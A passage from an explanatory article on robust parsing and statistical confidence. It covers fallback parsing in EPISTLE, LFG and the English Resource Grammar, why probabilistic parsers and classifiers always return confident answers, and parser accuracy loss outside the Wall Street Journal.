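The procedure uses the pieces that a strict parser throws away. It first chooses a main piece, preferably a clause with a subject and a tensed verb, taking the one that covers the most words. Then it attaches the leftover pieces on either side until it has used the whole string. For example, the small grammar could not parse *The nurse phoned the doctor and the patient* because it had no rule for *and*. The main piece would be *The nurse phoned the doctor*, with *and* and *the patient* attached to its right. The tree would not show that the nurse phoned the patient, but it would have the rest of the sentence right.

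Jensen and Heidorn did not see the fitting procedure as a replacement for rules, and wrote that "a fit is only as good as its grammar". When they reran 163 of the failed sentences in July 1982, an enlarged set of 300 rules parsed 109 of them, and the fitting procedure handled the other 54. They blamed 14 of these on missing dictionary information and expected the remaining 40, about a quarter of the 163, always to need fitting. In a later run on the whole collection, 27% of the sentences got a fitted parse.

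EPISTLE kept the warning by labelling the top of each parse tree, SENT for an ordinary tree and FITTED for a fitted one, so any program that used the trees could tell them apart. The person reading the corrections could see the difference too. *Parse Fitting and Prose Fixing*, by Jensen, Heidorn and colleagues, prints examples in which a mistake found in a full parse comes under the heading "GRAMMATICAL ERROR" and one found in a fitted parse under "POSSIBLE GRAMMATICAL ERROR".

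EPISTLE used constraint relaxation to find such mistakes. If a parse fails because a singular subject has a plural verb, the program can drop the requirement that they agree, try again, and record which requirement it dropped. A writer who typed *A carbon copy of the forms are enclosed* would then get a parse and a suggestion to change *are* to *is*. This is more useful than returning no parse, and it doesn't conceal the error as a parse without comment would.

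A grammar with relaxed rules has more ways to misread a sentence. One letter contained *What exactly does that 15 months do*, followed by a full stop. The writer meant a 15-month period, and the sentence needed only a question mark. An early version of the grammar found three parses. One led to the suggestion *What exactly does that 15 month does*. Another produced the right correction, but from a tree that made *that 15 months do* a subordinate clause. All three were full parses, so their corrections appeared under the firm heading, without the word "possible". Jensen and colleagues tightened the rules to block all three. The heading correctly indicated that the program had not needed the fitting procedure, but this was no evidence that the parse was right.

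Relaxation is also limited because someone has to decide in advance which requirements the parser may drop. Jensen and Heidorn doubted that any such list could cover the variety of odd sentences in real text. Later researchers tried dropping every requirement, so that any two pieces could combine, but Flickinger and Packard report in *Robust Parsing in HPSG* that this took far more computation.

By 2002 a fallback could bring a hand-written grammar's coverage to 100% on ordinary newspaper text. *Parsing the Wall Street Journal using a Lexical-Functional Grammar*, by Riezler, King and colleagues, describes a fragment grammar that divides a sentence into well-formed chunks when no complete parse exists. It prefers the division with the fewest chunks, so it chooses a noun phrase and a clause over two noun phrases and a verb phrase. A word that fits into no chunk stands alone. For the truncated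 sentence *The golden share was scheduled to expire at the beginning of*, the parser built a clause from everything up to *beginning* and left *of* by itself, with both under a top node labelled FRAGMENTS.

When a sentence took too much time or memory, their parser switched to "skimming", which limits the work it does on each remaining part. On a standard test section of the newspaper, 74.7% of sentences got an ordinary full parse, and the other 25.3% got fragments, skimming or both. The headline figure of 100% includes this quarter, which a strict parser would have left blank or might never have finished. About 1.9% of all sentences got a full parse after skimming. These have no FRAGMENTS node, so a user who looked only at the tree would presumably take them for ordinary parses.

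The English Resource Grammar eventually got a fallback too. Flickinger and Packard wrote two "bridging" rules that together let any two pieces combine. Each time the parser joins two pieces this way, it adds an item named "bridge" to its representation of the sentence's meaning, so other programs can detect that a bridging rule was used. They trained a statistical model on 500 newspaper sentences to choose between bridged and ordinary parses, and tested it on another 500. With few exceptions, the model chose an ordinary parse when a good one was available. The 2018 release included the bridging rules but turned them off by default.

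All these systems returned some output where there would have been no parse, but kept a record of where they did so. The record is useful only if someone reads it. Coverage figures are no substitute, because a parser with a fallback scores 100% whatever the quality of its trees. Van Noord's *Robust Parsing, Error Mining, Automated Lexical Acquisition, and Evaluation* (2006) argued against using coverage to measure robustness at all, and proposed measuring how much accuracy varies between sentences and between collections of text.

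Users of MINIPAR, a 1990s parser with a hand-written grammar, could easily miss its incomplete analyses. Kakkonen and Sutinen ran it on more than 800,000 sentences from six kinds of text for their 2008 paper, *Coverage-based Evaluation of Parser Generalizability*. It returned something for practically every sentence, so its failure rate was 0.0%, but 27.9% of its analyses did not connect all the words into one structure. To find this out, Kakkonen and Sutinen had to write software that checked each analysis for a single root with a path to every word. They suggested that parsers should report whether an analysis is complete, ideally with a score for how reliable it is.

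MINIPAR's analyses were complete for 88.0% of newspaper sentences but for only 34.4% of sentences from the Bible, the Koran and the Book of Mormon. The most common problem was that the parser left *And* or *Or* unattached at the start of a sentence. A strict parser would have returned nothing for about two-thirds of the sentences from the scriptures, making the problem obvious, but MINIPAR returned an analysis for nearly every verse.

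## Why does a statistical system always return an answer?

A statistical parser compares the trees it can build and returns the most probable one, even when all of them are bad. It can therefore usually return something for every sentence without a fallback, whereas a hand-written grammar needs one, such as EPISTLE's fitting procedure.

### The most probable tree

Call the sentence *s* and a tree for it *t*. The parser looks for the tree with the highest posterior probability, P(t | s), which is the probability of the tree given the sentence:

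best tree = the t that maximises P(t | s), where P(t | s) = P(t, s) / P(s)

P(t, s) is the probability of the tree and the words together, which in a simple parser is the product of the rule probabilities. P(s), the probability of the sentence, is the sum of P(t, s) over all its trees. Since P(s) is the same for every tree of a given sentence, dividing by it can't change which tree ranks highest. As Manning and Schütze show, the parser can skip the division and maximise P(t, s).

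These products are tiny. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses invented probabilities to compare two trees for the sentence *Book the dinner flight*. The sensible tree, in which the flight serves dinner, gets 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, and one in which someone books a flight on behalf of the dinner gets 6.1 × 10⁻⁷. The parser still returns the first tree, because it has no minimum probability that a tree must reach.

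A parser that works this way returns nothing only if the grammar allows no tree or if every tree has a probability of zero. To make sure there was a tree, researchers made their grammars very permissive. Manning and Schütze give the example of a post office that *will hold out discounts*. One silly tree treats *hold* as a verb without an object, followed by a prepositional phrase, *out discounts*. A grammarian could block it by requiring *hold* to have an object, but the grammar would then reject *the sandbags held* in a sentence about a flood. A statistical parser can allow both patterns and use probabilities to choose between them.

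According to Manning and Schütze, the grammar that Eugene Charniak derived from a treebank in 1996 put almost no restriction on which part of speech could come next, so it could parse any sentence, and its scores were not far below those of the best parsers of the time. Earlier, a group at IBM had its linguist aim for a grammar that could parse everything, and used statistics from a treebank to choose the tree. On sentences of 7 to 17 words made up of common vocabulary, the statistics picked the right tree about 75% of the time, against about 60% for the linguist's best hand-written preferences. People had good reasons to build parsers that always return an answer, since the same design also gave more right answers.

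### Keeping every probability above zero

Zeros arise easily when a program estimates probabilities by counting. Chen and Goodman give the example of the word pair *burnish the* in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. The obvious estimate of the probability that *the* follows *burnish* is the number of times the pair occurs in the training text, divided by the number of times *burnish* occurs. If the pair never occurs, the estimate is zero. The program multiplies such estimates to get the probability of a sentence, so a single zero makes the result zero, however ordinary the other words are.

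Smoothing replaces such zeros with small positive numbers. The simplest method is to pretend that every pair occurred once more than it did. Suppose that *burnish* occurs 50 times in the training text and the vocabulary has 10,000 words:

P(the | burnish) = (0 + 1) / (50 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0001

The denominator grows by 10,000 because each word in the vocabulary gets one extra count as a possible next word after *burnish*. A sentence containing *burnish the* now has a low probability instead of zero.

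This method is crude. If 30 different words followed *burnish* in the training text, they would now share only 80 of the 10,050 counts, and more than 99% of the probability would go to pairs that never occurred. *Burnish thou* would get the same probability as *burnish the*. Chen and Goodman compared several methods on newspaper text and other collections, and found that adding a constant to the counts worked badly. Better methods also take account of how common the second word is on its own, which favours *the* over *thou*.

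Parsers use a similar method for pairs of words linked in a tree. Collins's parser, described in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies*, estimates how likely it is that one word depends on another, for example that *registrar* is the object of *phoned*. If the training data contain both words in the same sentence at a similar distance, the parser gives some weight to whether they were linked there. A single example gets half the weight, and nine examples get 90%. If there are none, the parser backs off to one of the words plus the other's part of speech, and if that fails too, to the two parts of speech alone. It can then link *registrar* to *phoned* because nouns after verbs are often their objects.

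Backing off is a large part of why statistical parsers are useful. But the parse tree looks the same whether a link between two words is based on a hundred examples of the pair or on none.

### What the percentage leaves out

A parser can print the posterior probability of its tree, but this percentage only compares trees for the same sentence. It can be high even when the whole sentence is improbable under the parser's model, so it is an unreliable warning of unfamiliar input. The following example uses invented numbers, and each sentence has only two possible trees.

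| | Familiar sentence | Alien sentence |
|---|---|---|
| P(t, s) for the better tree | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| P(t, s) for the other tree | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻³¹ |
| P(s), the sum of the two | 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10 × 10⁻³¹ |
| P(t \| s) for the better tree | 90% | 90% |

Under this model, the alien sentence is a trillion times less probable than the familiar one, which is evidence that it differs from the training data. Dividing by P(s) cancels that factor and leaves only the ratio between the two trees' probabilities, which is nine to one for both sentences.

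The 90% is calculated correctly, but it depends on the assumption that one of the two trees is right. The calculation assigns no probability to "none of these", so the two percentages still add up to 100% if the correct tree is not among the candidates or the model's probabilities are unreliable for this kind of text.

P(s) alone would not make a good alarm either, because every extra word makes a sentence less probable. If each word reduces the probability by a factor of 1,000 on average, four more words reduce it by a factor of a trillion, so a familiar kind of sentence could be as improbable as the alien one just by being four words longer. A warning based on P(s) would have to allow for length, and probably for rare but harmless names. Researchers have tried several ways to recover the evidence that the division removes.

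### Words outside the vocabulary

Speech recognisers drop the same kind of evidence. Let X be the recorded sound and W a string of words. The recogniser looks for

best W = the W that maximises P(X | W) P(W) / P(X)

P(X | W) measures how well the sound fits the words, and P(W) measures how likely those words are in that order. P(X), the probability of the sound itself, is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser drops it and maximises P(X | W) P(W). Lv, Wang and Lu point out in *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* that the remaining score shows which string of words is most likely, but not how good the match is, and that scores for different recordings are not comparable.

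Most speech recognisers of the early 2000s could output only words from a fixed list. Suppose *registrar* is not on the list and someone says *The nurse phoned the registrar*. The recogniser returns the listed words that best match the sound, perhaps *The nurse phoned the register*. A strict parser that also lacked the word *registrar* would have stopped there if given the original sentence in writing. But it would accept the recogniser's output, because *register* is an ordinary noun.

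A word missing from a recogniser's vocabulary often causes errors in the words around it too. Bazzi (2002), in *Modelling Out-of-Vocabulary Words for Robust Speech Recognition*, studied requests to JUPITER, a weather information system at MIT whose callers kept naming cities outside its vocabulary. The recogniser got 14% of words wrong in requests whose words were all in its vocabulary, and 51% in requests that included a word that was not. The missing word itself explains only part of this increase, because the recogniser may replace it with two short words, or with one that takes in some of the next word's sound, and then misrecognise the neighbouring words. Bazzi adds that requests with out-of-vocabulary words are often about something other than the weather and would be hard to recognise anyway, so the 37-point gap overstates the effect of the missing words.

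Bazzi notes that people may repeat a request several times without knowing that the system cannot recognise one of their words. This happens less often with a longer word list. With a few thousand words, as many as 3% of the words people say may be missing from the list, and with more than 64,000 well-chosen words the share can fall below 1%. It never reaches zero, because people keep coining words and naming things.

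Smoothing is only partly responsible for this, since a recogniser returns an answer even without it. If the probability of *burnish the* is zero, a recogniser can't output the phrase however clearly someone pronounces it, as Chen and Goodman point out. It returns a similar-sounding phrase instead. Smoothing prevents this silent error by giving the phrase a nonzero probability.

### More certain further out

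The simple parser and the speech recogniser described above discard the probability of the input, though one could at least try to recover it. Other systems never estimate it. A discriminative classifier estimates only the probability of each label given the input. Collins's parser similarly estimates P(t | s) directly, and Manning and Schütze note that there is no general way to turn such a model into one that gives the probability of a sentence.

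Consider a classifier that sorts messages to a hospital into urgent and routine. It adds up weights for the words in a message to get a score *z*, and converts the score into a confidence that the message is urgent:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, the boundary between the two labels. Suppose the word *pain* adds 1 each time it occurs and every other word adds nothing. A message that contains *pain* twice has a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. A message that contains it six times has a score of 6, three times as far from the boundary, and a confidence of 0.998.

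If no message in the training data contained *pain* more than twice, the classifier's designers have no evidence about messages that contain it six times. Such a message might come from a patient in agony, or it might be an advertisement for a pain clinic. A cautious person would be less sure about it, but the classifier's confidence goes up, because the formula depends only on which side of the boundary the message is on and how far away it is. The classifier applies a pattern from ordinary messages to unusual ones, where nobody has checked that the pattern holds.

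Neural networks can do the same thing. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a very common type, in which each unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region its scores change at a constant rate in any given direction, as they do in the hospital classifier. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region that continues without end in that direction. For almost any direction, one label's lead over the others then keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 100%.

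Refusing to answer when confidence is low therefore doesn't work, because confidence is highest on the inputs where refusal is most needed. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks avoid this problem. In these networks, each training example contributes to the scores according to how close it is to the input. When the input is far from all the examples, the contributions approach zero, and the network gives every label roughly the same probability.

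The proof about high confidence applies only where inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly cover images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. It is also weaker for language, where a network usually looks up each word's numbers in a fixed table, which limits how large its inputs can be. For language systems, the theorem is a reason to distrust high confidence on unfamiliar input, but it doesn't prove that confidence will be high.

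### Statistical parsers that did fail

A statistical system can fail to return an answer. *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling* describes a parser that reads a sentence from left to right while keeping a set of partial trees. To save time, it discards any partial tree that is much less probable than the best one, and the cut-off becomes stricter as the set grows. A new partial tree must be at least 1/100,000 as probable as the best when the set holds 100 trees, and at least 1/100 as probable when it holds 1,000. The parser cannot go back, so it sometimes discards the only partial tree that would have fitted the rest of the sentence, leaving it with no complete parse.

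The smoothed parser found no complete tree for about 41 of the 2,416 sentences (1.7%) in a standard newspaper test. For each, it took its best partial tree, attached the leftover words at the top and returned the result, much as EPISTLE did. The published accuracy includes these patched trees, though the failure rate appears beside it. An earlier parser by Roark and Johnson, which did not smooth its probabilities, found complete trees for fewer sentences as they made its probabilities depend on more context, a trend the smoothed parser did not show.

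In another test, on a somewhat larger set of sentences, the researcher removed the punctuation. Accuracy fell from about 85% to between 82% and 83%, but the share of sentences without a complete tree also fell, from 1.7% to 0.2%. Anyone judging output quality by the number of failed parses would have thought the parser was improving.

Carroll and Briscoe's parser failed far more often. It used statistics to rank parse trees, but the trees had to obey a hand-written grammar, and it found no such tree for 21% of the sentences in a collection of American writing and 31% of those in transcripts of British radio. Carroll and Briscoe smoothed the probabilities, but smoothing only helps with analyses that the grammar permits. If the grammatical features of two phrases clashed, the parser gave the analysis a probability of zero.

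Many of the failures on the American collection occurred because the parser accepted only complete sentences, and the collection included fragments of dialogue. Carroll and Briscoe kept that requirement because dropping it would have created more ambiguity, and because they mainly wanted full clauses from which to learn how verbs behave. For that purpose, a missing parse did little harm, but a bad one would have added noise to their data.

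Designers can also let a system return more than one answer when it is uncertain. In *Comparing a Linguistic and a Stochastic Tagger*, Samuelsson and Voutilainen set up a statistical part-of-speech tagger that, like the rule-based tagger they compared it with, could leave more than one label on a word. When the statistical tagger had to choose one label per word, it got 4.7% of words wrong. When it kept every label above a certain probability, an average of 1.09 labels per word, 2.6% of words were left without the right one. It always kept the most probable label, even when that label fell below the cut-off, though Samuelsson and Voutilainen could have programmed it to leave such words unlabelled.

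Another option is to add "none of these" to the list of candidates. Bazzi did this for speech by letting the recogniser treat part of a recording as a string of speech sounds that need not form a listed word. On the weather requests, it detected 70% of the unlisted words with a false alarm rate below 3%. The error rate on requests whose words were all listed rose slightly, from 10.9% to 11.2%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) applies a similar idea to classifiers. It adds an extra label to the network and proves that, far from the training data, this label dominates the original ones. Both methods still choose the most probable candidate, which can now be the added one when the ordinary ones are poor.

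### The next word

A neural language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, writes by choosing one word after another. (Strictly, it chooses tokens, which may be words or parts of words.) The probability of the next word given the text so far has the same form as the probability of a tree given a sentence:

P(next word | text so far) = P(text so far, next word) / P(text so far)

A neural model directly estimates the probability of each possible next token. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. The resulting probabilities add up to 1 even when the text is strange, so the division removes the evidence of that strangeness. Since *e* to any power is greater than zero, no permitted token gets a probability of exactly zero, and the model needs no separate smoothing. It can also handle rare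 and invented words by building them from smaller pieces.

A statistical language model always has a next token to choose, whatever the prompt. If someone asks for the name of the registrar at a hospital that doesn't exist, the model might give one surname a 90% probability when its reply reaches the name. This would mean that the surname was much more likely than any other continuation, but it would not be evidence that the hospital or the registrar was real.

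A parser's candidates are all trees, whereas a language model's possible outputs include the sentence *I can't find a hospital with that name*. The model can even return an empty reply by choosing the end-of-text token first. The mechanism that always produces a next token can therefore produce a refusal, and developers can train a model to make refusals more probable when it lacks the information. But the model still selects a refusal by the same process as any other reply, so it will refuse only if the refusal is a more probable continuation than the invented surname.

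## How much accuracy did statistical parsers lose outside their training data?

A statistical parser returns a tree for almost every sentence, so people can learn how many of its trees are wrong only by annotating a sample of the text and comparing the parser's trees with the annotations. Annotation is slow and expensive, so for years most researchers working on English tested their parsers on one newspaper, the Wall Street Journal.

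The Penn Treebank, an annotated collection from the University of Pennsylvania, includes about 40,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, or about a million words. By convention, researchers trained parsers on most of these sentences and ran the final test on 2,416 others. Scores rose for a decade, but the test could not show whether parsers were getting better at English or just at the Journal. A system has dataset brittleness if its accuracy drops on text from outside the collection it was trained on. MacKinlay, Dridan and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-Domain Effects on Parse Selection for Precision Grammars*, call this "domain-brittleness".

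### How a tree gets its score

Researchers usually score a tree by its brackets. A bracket is a phrase label together with the words that the phrase covers, such as "noun phrase: *the patient*". Precision (P) is the share of the parser's brackets that also appear in the annotator's tree, and recall (R) is the share of the annotator's brackets that the parser found. The F-measure combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

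The small grammar gives *The nurse phoned the patient from Leeds* two trees with seven brackets each, six of which are the same. The seventh is the noun phrase *the patient from Leeds* in one tree and the verb phrase *phoned the patient* in the other. If a parser picks the wrong tree, precision and recall are both 6/7, so the F-measure is 86%, even though the parser got the sentence's only ambiguity wrong.

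A parser with an F-measure of 90% can therefore make mistakes in most of its trees, even on familiar text. In *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012) ran thirteen parsers on the Journal test. A widely used one by Eugene Charniak had an F-measure of 89.7%, but only 37% of its trees matched the annotators' trees completely. All thirteen parsers returned a tree for more than 99.8% of the sentences.

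### Journal parsers on other text

For a comparison, researchers turned to the Brown corpus, a sample of many kinds of American writing. The part with trees in the same style as the Journal's has about 25,000 sentences, mostly fiction such as mysteries, romances and adventure stories. Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, took a parser modelled on one of Collins's and varied the text it learned from. These are the results for sentences of up to 40 words, as McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) give them in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*:

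| Trained on | Tested on | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Journal | 86.4% |
| Journal | Brown | 80.6% |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0% |
| Journal and Brown | Brown | 84.3% |

The Journal-trained parser scored 5.8 points lower on Brown than on the Journal. A parser trained on Brown itself scored 84.0% there, about 3.4 points higher than the Journal-trained parser, so that much of the loss came from training on the wrong kind of text. The rest presumably arose because Brown is harder to parse or because there was less of it to learn from.

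The Brown training set had roughly 370,000 words and the Journal's had 950,000, yet the smaller set gave better results on Brown because it matched the test text. Adding all the Journal sentences to the Brown ones gained only 0.3 points. Another team later gained 0.9 points from the same combination by giving the Brown sentences more weight, so the Journal data were slightly more useful for fiction than they first seemed.

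More accurate parsers also lost accuracy outside their training data. McClosky and colleagues found that the Charniak parser, which scored 89.7% on the Journal, scored 82.9% on Brown. Its errors rose by two-thirds, from about 10 brackets in 100 to about 17.

### What the parser had learned about the Journal

Gildea found that removing all of the parser's statistics on pairs of words lowered its accuracy by only half a point. These statistics had seemed an obvious cause of the loss on other kinds of text, because a parser trained on financial news learns which nouns go with *rose* and *fell*, which helps little in parsing a love story.

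Bikel's *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model* found that word pairs made little difference because they rarely changed the probabilities much. The nouns that follow *with*, for example, have roughly the same probabilities as the nouns that follow prepositions in general. The earlier explanation was that any given pair is too rare to be useful. This seemed to be supported by the fact that a similar parser found statistics on a pair in only 1.49% of its searches, but most of those searches were for trees that it went on to reject. Among the trees it finally chose, the figure was 28.8%, so it was using word pairs quite often.

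If word pairs added only half a point, losing that benefit can explain only a small part of the drop on other text. Much of the rest probably came from differences in grammar. In *The Domain Dependence of Parsing*, Sekine broke the parse trees of the Brown corpus into their smallest pieces, each a phrase and its immediate parts, and counted them separately for 15 kinds of text. In romance fiction, the most common piece was a noun phrase consisting of a single pronoun, such as *she*, which made up 9.5% of the total. That piece was not among the five most common in press reports. The most common piece there was a preposition followed by a noun phrase, which made up 8.4% of the total, compared with 5.8% in romance.

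A simple statistical parser learns such proportions. In the Leeds example, the parser had the nurse phoning from Leeds because verb phrases in its treebank had a prepositional phrase attached more often than noun phrases did. In another kind of text the reverse might be true, but the parser would still make the same choice and give it the same 60% probability.

Sekine also trained a parser on equal amounts of different kinds of text. On press reports, it found 66.6% of the annotators' brackets when trained on other press reports and 62.2% when trained on fiction. For all eight kinds of text, the best training set was text of the same kind or from its broader class (fiction or non-fiction), never a mixture of all eight. On press reports, the parser needed three to four times as much mixed text to match the accuracy it reached with about 48,000 words of press reports.

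Sekine concluded that developers should build a separate grammar for each kind of text. Accuracy levelled off after only 20,000 to 60,000 words of training text, which made this seem feasible, but the parser was weak, and a better one with more to learn would probably have kept improving for longer. McClosky and colleagues called the position coherent but noted that few researchers shared it. Most wanted one parser that would work on any text, as would a user with many kinds of documents.

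### What the user saw

None of these losses changed what the output looked like. Kummerfeld and colleagues print a parser's tree for a sentence from the Journal, *He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986*. The annotators attached *in 1986* to *named*, since that is when he got the job. The parser attached it to *Applied*, the company's name, as though the phrase described the company as it was in 1986.

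The misplaced phrase makes every phrase around it longer. In the annotators' tree, the phrase beginning with *chief* ends at *Applied*, but in the parser's tree it runs on to *1986*. The same happens to the phrase beginning with *of*. Eight of the parser's 12 brackets match the annotators' 11, leaving four extra and three missing, for an F-measure of 70%. One misplaced phrase in the Leeds sentence gave a score of 86%, so a seven-point fall in the average can't be converted directly into a number of mistakes.

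The tree is complete, and every phrase in it has a permissible form. A program that used the tree to list appointments would record this one without a date, or attach the date to the company. A reader would spot the mistake at once, but parsers are usually used on text that nobody has time to read.

The parser made this mistake on the kind of text it was trained on. On other text, Kummerfeld and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the additional errors involved attaching whole clauses in the wrong place or wrongly joining phrases with words like *and*. The parser did especially badly at both on humorous writing, which included sentences like *She was a living doll and no mistake*. In e-mail and blogs, it had trouble with web addresses and phone numbers, which do not occur in the Journal treebank. It mistook the *ta* in *I'm out ta here* for a name.

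### Sentences with mistakes in them

Text can also be unfamiliar because the writer made a mistake. In *Treebanks Gone Bad*, Foster tested this by automatically adding errors to the 2,416 Journal test sentences. The program removed a word, added one, swapped one for a similarly spelled word, broke the agreement between a subject and its verb, or changed a verb's form. Foster based the mix of errors on real mistakes collected from newspapers, e-mails, academic papers and web forums. A second program made the smallest possible change to each annotated tree, so that the correct tree for a damaged sentence showed the structure its writer would have meant. For *A romance in coming your way*, the correct tree treats *in* as a misspelled verb.

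Foster then ran two parsers trained on ordinary Journal text:

| Test sentences | Collins-style parser | Charniak and Johnson's parser |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 85.9% | 91.3% |
| One error each | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Two errors each | 75.9% | 81.9% |

Each error lowered the score by about five points. Subject-verb disagreement did little harm, and Charniak and Johnson's parser still scored 90.0% on those sentences. Misspellings that produced another real word did more harm, lowering the score to 83.7%. Given *That figure climbing to about 47%*, where an error had changed the verb to *climbing*, the Collins-style parser took *figure* for the verb and *That* for its subject.

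An ideal precision grammar, which parses only grammatical sentences, would have returned nothing for about nine in ten of the test sentences with one error. This estimate is based on Foster's check of 500 sentences damaged in the same way, which found that between 5% and 13% of each type were still grammatical by accident. For instance, *She steered Melissa round a corner* loses a word and becomes *She steered round a corner*. The statistical parsers got most of the structure right despite the damage, as a human reader would, and Foster reasonably counts this as better than no parse. But neither parser flagged the error, which EPISTLE would have tried to do.

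Training on damaged sentences as well as ordinary ones helped somewhat. The score of Charniak and Johnson's parser rose from 86.5% to 88.1% on sentences with one error, and fell by half a point on undamaged ones. Retraining also introduced new mistakes. The original parser correctly ignored the agreement error in *The negotiations allocates about 15% to foreign suppliers*, but the retrained one labelled *allocates* as a noun and treated the sentence as missing its verb.

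### A mild loss, often cheap to reduce

The Charniak parser lost seven points on the Brown corpus, a kind of writing absent from its training data, but still got about five brackets in six right. That drop is mild compared with the English Resource Grammar's result when Baldwin and colleagues ran it on general British text, where it produced no parse for 82% of the strings.

Researchers could also recover much of the loss without annotating any fiction. McClosky and colleagues first added a reranker, a second statistical model that looks at the parser's 50 most probable trees and may promote a different one. On a separate set of Brown sentences, the Journal-trained parser's first choices scored 82.6%, but always picking the best of the 50 would have scored 91.9%. The parser had often built a much better tree than the one it returned but ranked it too low, whereas a strict grammar with a missing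 rule can't build the right tree at all.

The second step was self-training. McClosky and colleagues used the Journal-trained parser and reranker to parse 2.5 million sentences from the Los Angeles Times. They then added these trees to the training data, mistakes included, and retrained the parser. On the Brown test, the scores were:

| Parser's training text | Parser alone | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
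| Journal | 82.9% | 85.2% |
| Journal and machine-parsed news | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| Brown | 86.7% | 88.4% |

Together, the two steps raised the score from 82.9% to 87.8%, within a point of a parser and reranker trained entirely on Brown. It is surprising that more newspaper text helped with fiction, especially since the parser was learning from its own output. McClosky and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences filled gaps in what the parser had learned from the Journal.

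The recovery may have been less complete than this. When Kummerfeld and colleagues tested a public version of the parser with both improvements, it scored 92.1% on the Journal but only 83.6% to 85.9% on eight sections of the Brown corpus, and 81.2% on e-mail. The remedies also did less for text less like the Journal. On transcribed telephone conversations, McClosky and colleagues raised the score from 74.0% to 77.0%, which left nearly a quarter of the brackets wrong.

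Parsers trained on the Journal also lost between 8 and 13 points on biomedical abstracts, in experiments that MacKinlay and colleagues review. One team recovered 3.3 points with a biomedical part-of-speech tagger and a list of names from a medical thesaurus, and another gained 3.9 points through self-training.

Annotating a small amount of matching text could recover part of the lost accuracy. MacKinlay and colleagues tested the statistical model that ranks the English Resource Grammar's trees, using hiking brochures and Wikipedia articles. Training the model on matching text instead of the same amount of mismatched text raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, on a measure that scores links between words. Adding only about 750 matching sentences (11,000 words) to a mismatched training set raised it by 2 to 3 points. Someone still had to know that the text had changed and that the annotation was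 worth doing.

### Neural parsers and language models

Neural parsers have raised scores everywhere, but the gap remains. In *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a leading neural parser on the Journal and tested it on 1,000 sentences of dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and reviews. It scored 95.8% on the Journal and 87.4% on the other text. Its wrong brackets therefore tripled, from about 4 per 100 to about 13, whereas the Charniak parser's rose by two-thirds on Brown. This means the Journal score has become a worse guide to accuracy on other text, but it doesn't prove that newer parsers are more brittle, because the test texts differ.

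Accuracy varied widely around the average. On the full collection from which those 1,000 sentences came, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 92.1% for law and 84.3% for reviews with the same type of parser. Their paper, *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing*, describes an adaptation method in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, writes new sentences to fit trees from the target text. Training on the results raised the average from 87.1% to 88.5%. That is a small gain for a method more elaborate than self-training, and Guo and colleagues still call the problem unsolved.

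Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 parse sentences itself, after showing it five examples from the Journal. It scored 73.4% on the Journal and 65.0% on the other text, a loss of 8.4 points, nearly identical to the neural parser's. The loss may come partly from taking all the examples from the Journal. But GPT-4 had presumably read plenty of forum posts and reviews, so its loss also suggests that these texts are harder to parse and that unfamiliarity explains only part of the neural parser's drop.

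Unlike the older parsers, GPT-4 often failed in ways that a program could catch. It sometimes added words that were not in the sentence or returned mismatched brackets. A simple check can reject those trees, but not one that attaches *in 1986* to the wrong phrase. In Guo and colleagues' test on the five kinds of text, GPT-4 averaged 29.3% over all sentences and 78.7% over valid trees alone.

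## Which lost more on unfamiliar text, rules or statistics?

English statistical parsers lost accuracy outside the Wall Street Journal, but that doesn't tell us whether a hand-written grammar would have lost more. Answering that requires running both kinds of system on the same texts and scoring them the same way, which researchers rarely did. The closest to fair comparisons are an experiment on Dutch parsers, a translation competition with a surprise test, and a comparison of two part-of-speech taggers. The rule-based system did well each time, though perhaps as much because of its dictionary and the years of work behind it as because of its rules.

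### Dutch parsers on Wikipedia

Plank and van Noord compared three parsers of Dutch in *Grammar-driven versus Data-driven* (2010). One was Alpino, which van Noord had used for error mining. By then it had more than 800 hand-written rules, a large hand-made dictionary and many ways of guessing at unlisted words. The other two, MST and Malt, have no built-in knowledge of Dutch and learn from whatever treebank they are given. MST scores the possible links between words and searches for the tree with the highest total score. Malt builds its tree one step at a time, using a classifier to choose each step.

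All three parsers link each word to the word it depends on and give the link a label such as "subject". In *The nurse phoned the patient from Leeds*, the ambiguity is whether *from* links to *phoned* or to *patient*. The score is the percentage of words with both the right link and the right label, so a parser that gets only *from* wrong scores 6/7, or 86%.

The training text was 7,136 sentences from six newspapers, about 140,000 words. MST and Malt learned everything from it, while Alpino used it only to train the statistical model that ranks its parses. Plank and van Noord first tested each parser on newspaper sentences held back from training. Then they ran the parsers on 95 Wikipedia articles, which they sorted into ten topics, and on 186 documents from the Dutch Parallel Corpus on 13 topics, from medicine to pensions.

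To sum up the results, they proposed a measure called average domain variation:

average domain variation = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

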